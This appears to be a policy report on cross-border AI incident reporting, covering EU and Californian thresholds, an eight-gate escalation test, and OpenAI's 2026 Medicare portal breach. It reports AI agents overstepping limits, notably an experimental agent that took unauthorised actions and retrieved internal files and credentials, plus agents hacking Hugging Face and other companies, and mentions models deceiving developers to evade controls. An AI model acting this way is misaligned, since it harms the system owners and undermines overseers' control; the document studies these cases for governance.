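Shared records would help most at the start of the methotrexate case. Suppose a Kenyan official searches for dosage errors and finds a report from Peru involving the same American model but a different deployer. The official then has good reason to suspect the model rather than the Singaporean firm's instructions. If every similar report instead involves the Singaporean agent, the deployer is the more likely source. These patterns would not prove the cause, but they would help the official decide which government to call first.

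Few records have enough detail for such a search. Drug regulators can trace side effects to a numbered batch of a particular product, but the typical AI record is more like a report that "a medicine caused harm", according to Gomez and colleagues. More than a third of recent AI incidents have no known developer. An earlier review of the AI Incident Database found that only 214 of more than 750 incidents were annotated using the database's main taxonomy of harms, so a search by type of harm would have missed most of them.

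Even with better forms, a database would contain only what people chose to disclose, and investigators would have no right to logs that a developer kept private. Databases are also a poor guide to causes. Editors of the AI Incident Database accept a case if AI was a necessary link in the chain of events, even a minor one, and they judge this largely from public reports. Events that nobody reported are missing. These gaps are probably largest in countries where the press writes in languages other than English, because the OECD's monitor draws more heavily on English-language outlets.

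Some connections between incidents do not appear in AI companies' data. Four entries in the AI Incident Database concern Russian influence operations that used AI-generated articles and media. Intelligence analysts and journalists found that the four were connected. According to Gomez and colleagues, no developer's systems had produced any signal of the connection, so even complete sharing among AI companies would not have exposed the campaign.

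### What the law counts as reportable

Reporting laws can bring in cases that the press misses, but only those above a threshold. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 set very different thresholds, as Gomez and colleagues show by comparing their definitions. The World Health Organization (WHO) offers a third model, a list of diseases that countries must always report.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Whether harm must have happened |
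|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | A death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, except that a breach of fundamental rights obligations is enough by itself |
| SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception |
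| WHO: always-notify list | Any case of smallpox, wild-type polio, a new subtype of human influenza, or SARS | One case is enough, whatever its severity |

The weights that SB 53 refers to are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. One death is enough under the European definition if an AI system led to it, directly or indirectly, while a death counts under SB 53 only if it happened in one of the listed ways.

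The European definition is broader but harder to apply quickly. Officials can count deaths, but they need legal analysis to decide whether a company has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. Companies can also be unsure whether they have to report an incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report to the European Commission that the AI Act may not have required. A cautious company can report anyway, but the same uncertainty gives less cautious companies a reason to stay silent.

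Requiring confirmed harm creates a bigger problem. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may know at once but never learn what the thieves did with them. A hospital that later suffers an attack can see the damage but not which model the attackers used. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, and neither the developer nor the hospital can see both the theft and the harm it caused. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and use it to argue for mandatory reporting before harm is confirmed. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes some way towards this by treating the theft of weights as a reportable cybersecurity breach.

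Under the International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, a country must report any case of four listed diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO) without first assessing how serious it is. For other events, officials consider whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the country must notify the WHO, even if officials have not confirmed the cause.

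Nuclear law has an even simpler test, which is whether an accident's radiological effects could cross a border. If they could, a convention that countries adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster requires the government to give notice, even if the accident is mild at home.

A list of diseases that countries must always report works partly because laboratories can identify a disease such as smallpox. A similar list for AI incidents would need entries that officials can recognise with comparable confidence.

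### The eight gates

Gomez and colleagues drew on these regimes and on others from finance, cybersecurity and disaster relief. They collected 27 possible criteria and kept eight, which an assessor applies as a series of gates. A case has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" starts an international response, "alert" gives other countries information or support, and "discard" means no international response is warranted, although the developer or a national authority may still follow up.

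1. Was AI a causal factor? The assessor answers yes or no and records how confident the answer is. If the evidence is too thin to decide, the case stays in the process while others look for more.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military or national security systems, but Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Does the case call for immediate escalation? It does if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also does if somebody has stolen the weights of a model with serious potential for misuse and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down the system. Any one of these is enough, even if nobody has come to harm.
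4. Is the incident part of a pattern? The assessor looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause. The search goes back about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar setting or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. Related incidents go forward as one case with their harm combined.
5. How severe is the harm? The assessor first checks whether it fits one of ten categories, which range from physical injury to damage to democratic norms. Each category then gets a score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any one category means escalation.
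6. Does the spread of harm require other countries to act? Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. If harm is still spreading along a route that crosses borders, the assessor escalates when containment requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issues an alert.
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? If so, the assessor escalates even though the incident is no longer spreading.
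8. Was this a near miss? The assessor issues an alert if the averted harm would have scored 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Anything else ends in a discard.

In the methotrexate case, Kenya could protect its own patients by telling clinics to stop using the agent. If clinics in other countries also subscribed to it, protecting their patients would require the Singaporean firm or the American developer to act. Gate 6 would then lead to escalation even if all the confirmed poisonings were in Kenya.

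Gate 7 requires the most difficult estimate. The assessor considers recovery in four layers: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and repairing the damage to society. For each layer, *D* is the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 (full recovery) to 1 (no recovery). If the developer cannot regain control, *D* is 1 for that layer and the later ones, because nobody can repair a system they cannot direct.

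The true value of *D* may not be known for years, so the assessor starts with the worst value consistent with the first reports and revises it later. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, which holds that when an outcome is uncertain and may be permanent, it is valuable to keep options open until more is known. A government that rates an incident as minor too early may lose the chance to respond.

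Gate 4 depends on data that few people have. A developer can check whether two incidents involve the same component of its own systems, but finding the same behaviour in several companies' models requires incident data from all of them. Gomez and colleagues conclude that only a central coordinating body could do this.

### Ten incidents through the gates

The team then tested the gates on ten reported incidents and on variants of them. Of the ten, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded.

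| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence operations with generative AI | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted Russian disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
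| Researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

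The gates worked best on distinct events in which AI had a traceable role, such as the espionage campaign. They also gave a reasonable result in the school shooting case, where AI had provided a possible warning of the attack but had not helped cause it.

Harm that builds up over many small events was much harder to classify. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of serious mental distress. This worldwide estimate was not broken down by country, and the confirmed deaths and hospital cases came mostly from American reporting. The team therefore inferred from the chatbots' worldwide use that the harm crossed borders.

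The severity scale was little help because its higher levels describe tangible damage. The psychological cases scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add the scores.

A chatbot that is available worldwide and continually harms a small share of its users will always meet Gate 6's test for cross-border spread, so its case would stay escalated forever and the label would lose its meaning. Gomez and colleagues would instead set a normal range and escalate when harm rises above it, much as financial regulators do with fraud losses. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, lists agreed baselines among the next steps. Until these exist, each developer in effect decides for itself how much harm is normal.

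DORA, an EU law on the digital resilience of banks and other financial firms, is a better precedent for grouping separate incidents. It requires firms to combine incidents that occur within six months and share an apparent root cause. If the combined total crosses the threshold, the firm must treat the group as a major incident. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has such a rule.

The Moltbook case shows why near misses need their own gate. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, the digital keys that let software act on a user's behalf. They reported the flaw, and the exposure ended within hours. The actual harm scored 2 or 3, but a criminal with the same access could have caused harm of 4 or 5. Gate 8 produced an alert, but in practice somebody would first have to volunteer the information, because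 neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires stand-alone reports of near misses.

### How much the test proves

This was a desk exercise in which one team designed the gates, picked the incidents and decided the answers. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might judge them differently, and they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. Most of the cases were already notorious or deliberately difficult, so the results give little indication of how many trivial incidents the gates would send to foreign governments. The two Russian cases also overlap, since both include the disinformation network.

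Some of the results do not fit the team's rules. Gate 2 excludes no field of use, yet the team discarded the Israeli case because it was military. They estimated its severity at 5, so the gates as written would have produced a sixth escalation. They also give different deciding reasons for escalating the Grok case, citing the combined severity of the images in one passage and their spread across borders in another. Officials in different countries will probably reach different answers with these gates if even the designers can.

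The exercise is better evidence for the weaknesses it exposed than for the gates. A law based on single incidents will miss a harm that consists of thousands of small ones, and that is clear even without trusting the team's scoring.

### The Medicare breach as a worked example

Gomez and colleagues published their gates in April 2026, two months before an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal, so the answers below are an illustration, not their findings. The answers are based on the assumptions that the direct harm was slight and that the agent had stopped by the time of the assessment.

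The breach passes the first two gates because an AI agent carried it out and there are no excluded fields. It involved neither weapons nor stolen weights, so it passes gate 3 only if OpenAI had lost control of the agent.

The gate's wording suggests a narrow reading, where control means the ability to intervene in a system, correct it or shut it down. On this reading, OpenAI had not lost control if it could switch the agent off, and the case goes on to gate 4. But elsewhere in the same paper, the trigger is an AI system that "has evaded the control" of its developer. On this broader reading, an agent that broke into a government portal had arguably evaded control while doing so, even if OpenAI could have switched it off at any time. The case would then go straight to an international response.

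On the narrow reading, the remaining gates lead to a milder result. At gate 4, an assessor would need OpenAI's records to determine whether the breach shared a cause with the company's other known break-in, at Hugging Face. If the two were unrelated, the Medicare case would go through the remaining gates alone. At gate 5, the assessor would find some harm to privacy, but below level 4. At gate 6, the assessor would find that the harm was confined to Australia and no longer spreading. At gate 7, the exposed data could not be made secret again, but the consequences would fall mainly on Australians.

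The remaining gate, gate 8, would result in an alert, because an intruder in a national health insurance system could plausibly have done severe damage and other companies' agents could fail in the same way. It would result in a discard if the assessor thought severe damage had never been likely.

The narrow reading fits the team's own practice better. They gave only an alert to the coding agent that attacked a maintainer, even though nobody had identified its operator or the model behind it. The narrow reading also fits their reasons for gate 3, which they reserve for cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. In the Medicare breach, no single party could see both, since OpenAI ran the agent and Australia held the data, but it is less clear that severe harm was likely.

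Even the narrow reading can give different answers at different times, because gate 3 requires a "confirmed" ability to stop the system. An Australian official who found an unknown agent in the portal could not have confirmed that anyone could shut it down, so the official would have had grounds to escalate at once. After OpenAI confirmed that the agent had stopped, the official would have had grounds only for an alert. Whether Australia should call for international help would have depended on information that only the developer could supply.

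## Notifying the affected country

Australia did not know that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare statistics portal until OpenAI emailed a public inbox 83 days later. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A country may depend entirely on a foreign company to learn of an AI incident, whereas it rarely fails to notice an airliner crash on its territory.

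### How Australia found out

Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal, which publishes aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the answer, took actions that OpenAI had not authorised and retrieved internal files from the service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account at length.

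In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when, and is the source for most of the dates below.

| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
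| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator | 92 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
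| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 97 |

The agent gained access between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Some accounts therefore use the earlier date and count 84 days until the email.

Of the 83 days, 54 passed before OpenAI documented the breach and 29 afterwards. The documents show only that the security team had a record by 12 August, so the company may have known slightly earlier, which would make the first figure too high and the second too low.

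These two delays had different causes. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out from a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, which it began after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. For the next 29 days, it knew but chose to keep investigating before telling anyone in Australia.

The Australian government took another nine days to inform its senior officials. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for security tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, according to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the Guardian. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency saw it. Staff began validating the report after the weekend, on Monday 14 September. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September,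 although the email had offered a briefing.

OpenAI's email may have slowed the response because it was written as a report of a "security vulnerability". The staff sensibly began by checking whether the flaw was real, but this did not lead them to ask whether a foreign company's agent inside a government system was also a matter for the prime minister.

Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said in ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) that ministers were unsure what the agent had done until the technical briefing. The briefing came twelve days after the government received the email. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

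### OpenAI's explanation and apology

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Human Resources Director's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026), the company had intended to give the affected agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kwon gave the same reason for the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

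The notice was inaccurate despite the extra month. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But in its statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. Officials who relied on the email would have had no reason to replace the credentials.

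OpenAI's models had also reached the websites of three other Australian public bodies. The company notified the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI said the institute's case did not meet its disclosure thresholds. The model had tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls, and the material it downloaded appears to have been public. The judgement may well have been reasonable, but OpenAI was applying its own threshold to an incident it had caused.

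Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon promised OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. The company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and will monitor new models more closely during training. Closer monitoring could matter more than faster notification, because most of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything.

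Its competitor Anthropic told the same inquiry that it would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Such a promise can still allow a long delay, as a case in Philadelphia shows. One of Anthropic's models sent the city's police a false tip in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Anthropic may have notified the police within days of discovering the tip, but they still complained of a delay of roughly two months.

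### What the Australian review found

Albanese's department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), led a rapid review. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the department worked with Services Australia, the country's AI safety institute, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate, an agency for electronic intelligence and cybersecurity.

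The review examined whether Australia's laws and procedures were adequate for an incident of this kind. It was not a safety investigation into why the model behaved as it did. It also would not meet Annex 13's standard of independence, because Services Australia helped review events it had taken part in.

PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* said OpenAI had been constructive since the first disclosure, but found both the timing and the method of that disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures for malicious cyberattacks, though well tested, were not designed to identify and respond to something this new. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider policy and regulatory implications early. This criticism of the government is fairly credible because PM&C had little to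 gain from making it.

The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Three of them bear directly on notification and international cooperation:

- Recommendation 1 is to exchange more information with leading AI developers, partly by joining international initiatives and expert forums. It also suggests staff exchanges with the companies.
- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits. This would include cyber incidents caused by agents and "misaligned" behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system's developer or user did not intend.
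- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of supporting timely reports of incidents and near misses. One example is legal protection for companies that disclose them, modelled on Australia's existing limits on how agencies may use what companies tell them about cyber incidents.

Recommendation 2 advises the government to encourage AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, explicitly to gain leverage over them. This could help because a government's powers largely stop at its border, and a company with staff and offices in Australia has more to lose by ignoring the Australian government. But few countries can expect to attract a leading developer's laboratory.

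The recommendations have not yet created a duty to report or set a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, and Albanese has promised a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists rapid notification among the duties under consideration. When a reporter asked Albanese whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

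### Who should notify whom

Under Annex 13, governments notify one another. If the State of occurrence is unaware of an accident, the country of registry or of the operator must tell it. Under that rule, the United States would have had to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but it could have done so only if OpenAI had first told the US government.

Notification is quickest when the company contacts the affected country directly, because the company is often the first to know and going through another government adds a step. A government might also hesitate to embarrass one of its own companies. But a company may minimise what happened, and a small country may struggle to get answers from it. If the company also sent a copy of the notice to its home government, the affected country would have someone else to ask.

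It is not always obvious which company should send the notice. In 2026 Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The laboratory ran the test and Google supplied the model, so each could have assumed that the other would report the incident. Making both responsible would produce some duplicate notices, but duplicates are better than no notice at all.

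The company also has to know which country to notify. OpenAI could tell from a web address that it had reached an Australian government service. In the methotrexate case, the American developer might know only that its customer was a firm in Singapore, while the Singaporean firm would know that the clinics were in Kenya. If only the developer had a duty to notify, the notice would reach Singapore but not Kenya. The deployer needs a duty as well, and the developer needs to warn every deployer whose system might have the same fault.

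OpenAI's email shows why the recipient matters. The company wrote separately to federal and state bodies, and its most serious notice went to an inbox that staff checked only once a day. If Australia had named one office to receive AI incident reports around the clock, that office could have connected the cases and alerted the right people. Companies would also have had no excuse for using a public email address.

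### The nuclear convention

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident already has such contact points. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union didn't publicly acknowledge the accident until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Countries adopted the convention that September.

When a release of radioactive material may cross a border, the government responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that are or may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation. It must also notify the IAEA.

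The government has to state what kind of accident it was, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where. It then supplies further details as they become available, such as the assumed cause, the likely course of the accident and the weather, which determines where the radiation will go. It must keep this information up to date and answer questions promptly. Each party to the convention names a contact point that can be reached at all times.

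The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for late notice. Its main lesson for AI is that a notice can be useful long before anyone understands the cause. Swedish officials in 1986 needed to know that a reactor had exploded and which way the wind was blowing. Similarly, Services Australia could have taken its portal offline without knowing why the model had gone beyond its task.

Nuclear accidents are an imperfect comparison. Governments license and inspect nuclear plants, so an operator already has a regulator to call, but most governments have no comparable relationship with AI developers. Neighbouring countries can also detect radiation from an accident that nobody has reported. Australia had no equivalent warning in June, and Albanese said an inquiry would examine why its security agencies had missed the breach.

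### How soon, and from when

AI reporting rules differ in how long they give companies and in who receives the report.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to the authority of the member state where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | Developer to the EU AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
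| California, SB 53 | Developer to the state's emergency office, or to an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from the start of 2027) | Developer to state authorities | 72 hours |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Developer to federal officials | Immediately |
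| Nuclear convention | Government to affected countries and the IAEA | "Forthwith" |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice makes the duty for general-purpose models more specific. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

The White House demand looks like the strictest of the American rules, but it came from a task force rather than a law. Hoefer describes a process for notifying the US government, and nothing in his description would require that government to pass a report on to Australia.

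The EU's rule for high-risk systems comes closest to a cross-border duty. It can require an American company to notify the French authorities about harm in France. However, it covers only systems on the European market, so an experimental model in internal testing would probably fall outside it. Among the US state laws, those of New York and Illinois allow much less time to report than California's but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. Fischer and Presta note that no case of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met that definition so far.

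A rule must also specify when the notification period starts. California counts from discovery, which is fair to a company that could not have known sooner but also favours one that does not monitor for incidents. Counting from the event would encourage monitoring, but a company could then break the law before it knew anything was wrong.

The word "discovery" needs a definition too. It could mean the moment when software flags a suspicious run, when an engineer reads the flag, or when the company's lawyers agree that something reportable has happened. Weeks can pass between these moments. A reasonable compromise is to count discovery from when the company has good grounds to suspect that its system has affected someone outside the company, even if it hasn't confirmed the details.

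### Applying a 48-hour rule to the Medicare breach

If a rule had required OpenAI to notify Australia within 48 hours of discovering the breach, the email would have been due by 14 August, counting from 12 August. OpenAI sent it 27 days later, so meeting that deadline would have shortened the total delay from 83 days to 56.

Longer limits would have achieved much of the same improvement.

| Time limit from discovery | Notice due by | Days earlier than the actual email |
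|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 14 August | 27 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

In this case, having any time limit would have mattered more than which limit applied. Even the slowest rule would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, and choosing 48 hours over 15 days would have brought it forward by another 13 days. The length of the limit matters more when an incident is still spreading. In the methotrexate case, patients were in hospital within two weeks, so a notice after 15 days would have been of little use to the clinics.

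An earlier notice would have let Services Australia repair the portal sooner. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. OpenAI therefore knew for at least 29 days about a weakness in a foreign government's system that the government was unaware of, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it. With earlier notice, Australian officials would also have begun their inquiries almost a month sooner, when any records of the agent's activity were fresher.

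But a 48-hour rule for companies would not have prevented the breach, recovered the files or shortened the first 54 days. It also would not have shortened the nine days the news took to reach senior Australian officials. If the government had also followed a 48-hour limit, those officials would have heard by 16 August instead of 19 September.

If the notification period had started at the breach, the deadline would have been 21 June, more than seven weeks before OpenAI had documented anything. A company can meet such a deadline only if it monitors its agents almost in real time.

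A better way to shorten the first delay is to require companies to check their agents' activity within a fixed period. If OpenAI had been required to review each run within 14 days and report any problem within another 48 hours, Australia would have heard by 5 July, 67 days earlier than it did. Any deadline counted from discovery would have saved much less time.

Such a duty could be expensive. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its retrospective review, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 dedicated processors. Continuous checks might cost less, because a company would have no backlog to search and could concentrate on agents with live internet access.

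### False alarms and unrepaired flaws

OpenAI's reason for waiting has some merit. A company that reports every suspicion within 48 hours will sometimes be wrong, and each false alarm takes time to check. Services Australia's staff needed about two days to validate one genuine report. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and a lower threshold would presumably produce many more notices, including some about incidents as minor as the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's. After several notices that prove false or trivial, an agency may stop reading them carefully.

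But a company often cannot resolve the doubt alone. OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key for the Victorian health information agency's reporting system and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies. Asking the agency would have answered this better than further investigation by OpenAI.

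False alarms are also easier to correct than late warnings, provided that the first notice is clearly preliminary. In that notice, the company could name the system, give the approximate time, describe what the AI model appears to have done and state its own level of confidence. The company could then send updates or withdraw the notice. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report, followed by a full one. Annex 13 likewise forbids countries from delaying a notice because details are missing.

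The danger of exposing an unrepaired flaw is a better reason to choose the channel carefully than to delay the notice. OpenAI's email described a weakness in a live government system and went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which is a poor place for that information. A first notice could identify the affected system and leave out the technical details until the owner replies through a secure channel. The owner would still know enough to take the system offline.

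Publication can follow a separate timetable. Security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the system's owner and allow time to fix it before they publish. The tabled messages show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A notification rule could prevent that by requiring immediate private notice and an agreed date for the public announcement. Other governments that use the same software might need a warning in between, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

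Legal risk can also discourage early notice. Recommendation 4 of the Australian review would protect companies that disclose incidents, while under recommendation 8, officials would consider new criminal penalties, including for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. If prosecutors could use a hurried first notice as evidence, a company's lawyers would have good reason to keep it vague. The government could bar prosecutors from using the notice as evidence but let them establish the same facts from other records. Companies would then risk less by reporting early, and they could still face charges for what they had done.

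## Choosing the lead country and the participants

Once the affected countries know about an AI incident, they must decide who leads the investigation and who else takes part. Aviation rules settle both in advance. The country where the aircraft came down leads, and a few others have a right to join. That approach would work for the Medicare breach, in which an American company's agent entered Australian systems, but not for the case of the chatbot Grok, which produced sexualised fake images of people in many countries over a few days around New Year 2026. Countries would have to agree on a lead for such a case, as ship accident investigators and privacy regulators have done before.

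### Which aviation roles carry over

*Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (Fiebig, 2019) proposed aviation-style investigations of computer security incidents, carried out by the computer emergency teams that almost every country already has. The teams would form a hierarchy, with industry teams at the bottom, national and regional bodies above them, and a new UN organisation modelled on ICAO at the top. The lowest body that covers everyone involved would investigate. An incident in several EU countries would therefore go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The UN organisation would take over if countries outside the EU were involved or the company contested ENISA's investigation.

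Fiebig's tree determines which country leads but gives the others no defined part. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies ways to govern AI models in use, distinguishes the parties involved with a model. A model has a developer, a deployer or integrator who serves it to others, and end users. It may also have a fine-tuner, who trains it further, or a scaffold-builder, who surrounds it with software that gives it tools and memory. These parties can be in different countries.

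The table matches Annex 13's roles to these parties. Neither Fiebig nor Ansari proposes this matching, which extends the aviation analogy.

| Role in Annex 13 | Nearest AI counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence | Country where people or systems suffered harm | Well if there is only one; the role splits if there are many |
| State of design | Developer's country | Well, unless another company has changed the model |
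| State of manufacture | Country of the company that adapted the model | Loosely, because adaptation can change how a model behaves, while an assembly line follows an approved design |
| State of the operator | Deployer's country | Well if one company runs the system; the role splits if several do |
| State of registry | None | No counterpart |
| No role of its own | Country that hosts the servers | A limited part would be enough |

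When an aircraft comes down outside any country's territory, the State of registry leads the investigation. AI has no such default because it has no equivalent registry. The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but an entry there does not give a system a nationality that other governments recognise. Governments could create a register that gave models a recognised nationality, but companies might then register wherever the investigators were least demanding, much as Facebook, in Fiebig's account, chose Ireland as its European base for its relaxed data rules.

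When a country lends facilities to an air accident investigation, the lead country may limit that country's participation to the matter it helped with. A hosting country is in a similar position. In the methotrexate case, Finland would help preserve data on its servers but would not need to attend meetings about why the agent misread "weekly".

The State of occurrence is the hardest role to assign. Suppose a user in Brazil has Grok undress a Canadian woman in a photograph, a server in the United States produces the picture, and people in Spain see it. Each of the four countries could claim the event happened there. Canada would be the best choice for a safety investigation, because the woman and the effects on her are there.

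Annex 13 gives few rights to a country whose only link to a crash is that its citizens died, since passengers often die abroad. AI mostly harms people where they live, so the victims' country would usually also be the State of occurrence, which has the strongest rights.

### The Grok images and the countries that responded

Grok's developer, xAI, and the social network X are both American companies in Elon Musk's group. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes in detail what happened. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's own website, where they could alter the picture and post the result on X. Within days, users had found harmless-looking words that made Grok produce sexualised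 fakes of real people, some of them children.

The companies said they noticed on 28 December. On 8 January, xAI blocked such requests to @Grok, the chatbot's public account on X, and limited image generation there to paying users. It extended the block to Grok's other versions on 14 January.

Nobody knows how many images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that it made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the number at 1.8 million for roughly the same period. X told the Canadian commissioner that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI had no reliable way to count the images made in its own app.

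Governments reacted quickly and separately. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, India demanded compliance reports, and Brazil's chief prosecutor called for an end to the sexualised content within five days, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*. Both bans were temporary.

France treated the matter as a possible crime. Two members of parliament contacted the Paris prosecutor on 2 January, and the office added the images to an existing inquiry into X, as Durand, Herrero and Marzolf (2026) report in *France*. Prosecutors raided X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk for questioning (Associated Press, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices*, 2026). In March they told the US Department of Justice they suspected that somebody had deliberately stirred up the controversy to raise the companies' value before a stock market listing, according to eNCA's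 *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. Musk did not appear on the scheduled day in April. On 7 May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge, as Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). By then the case also covered disinformation and complicity in denying crimes against humanity, according to Davies (2026) in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*.

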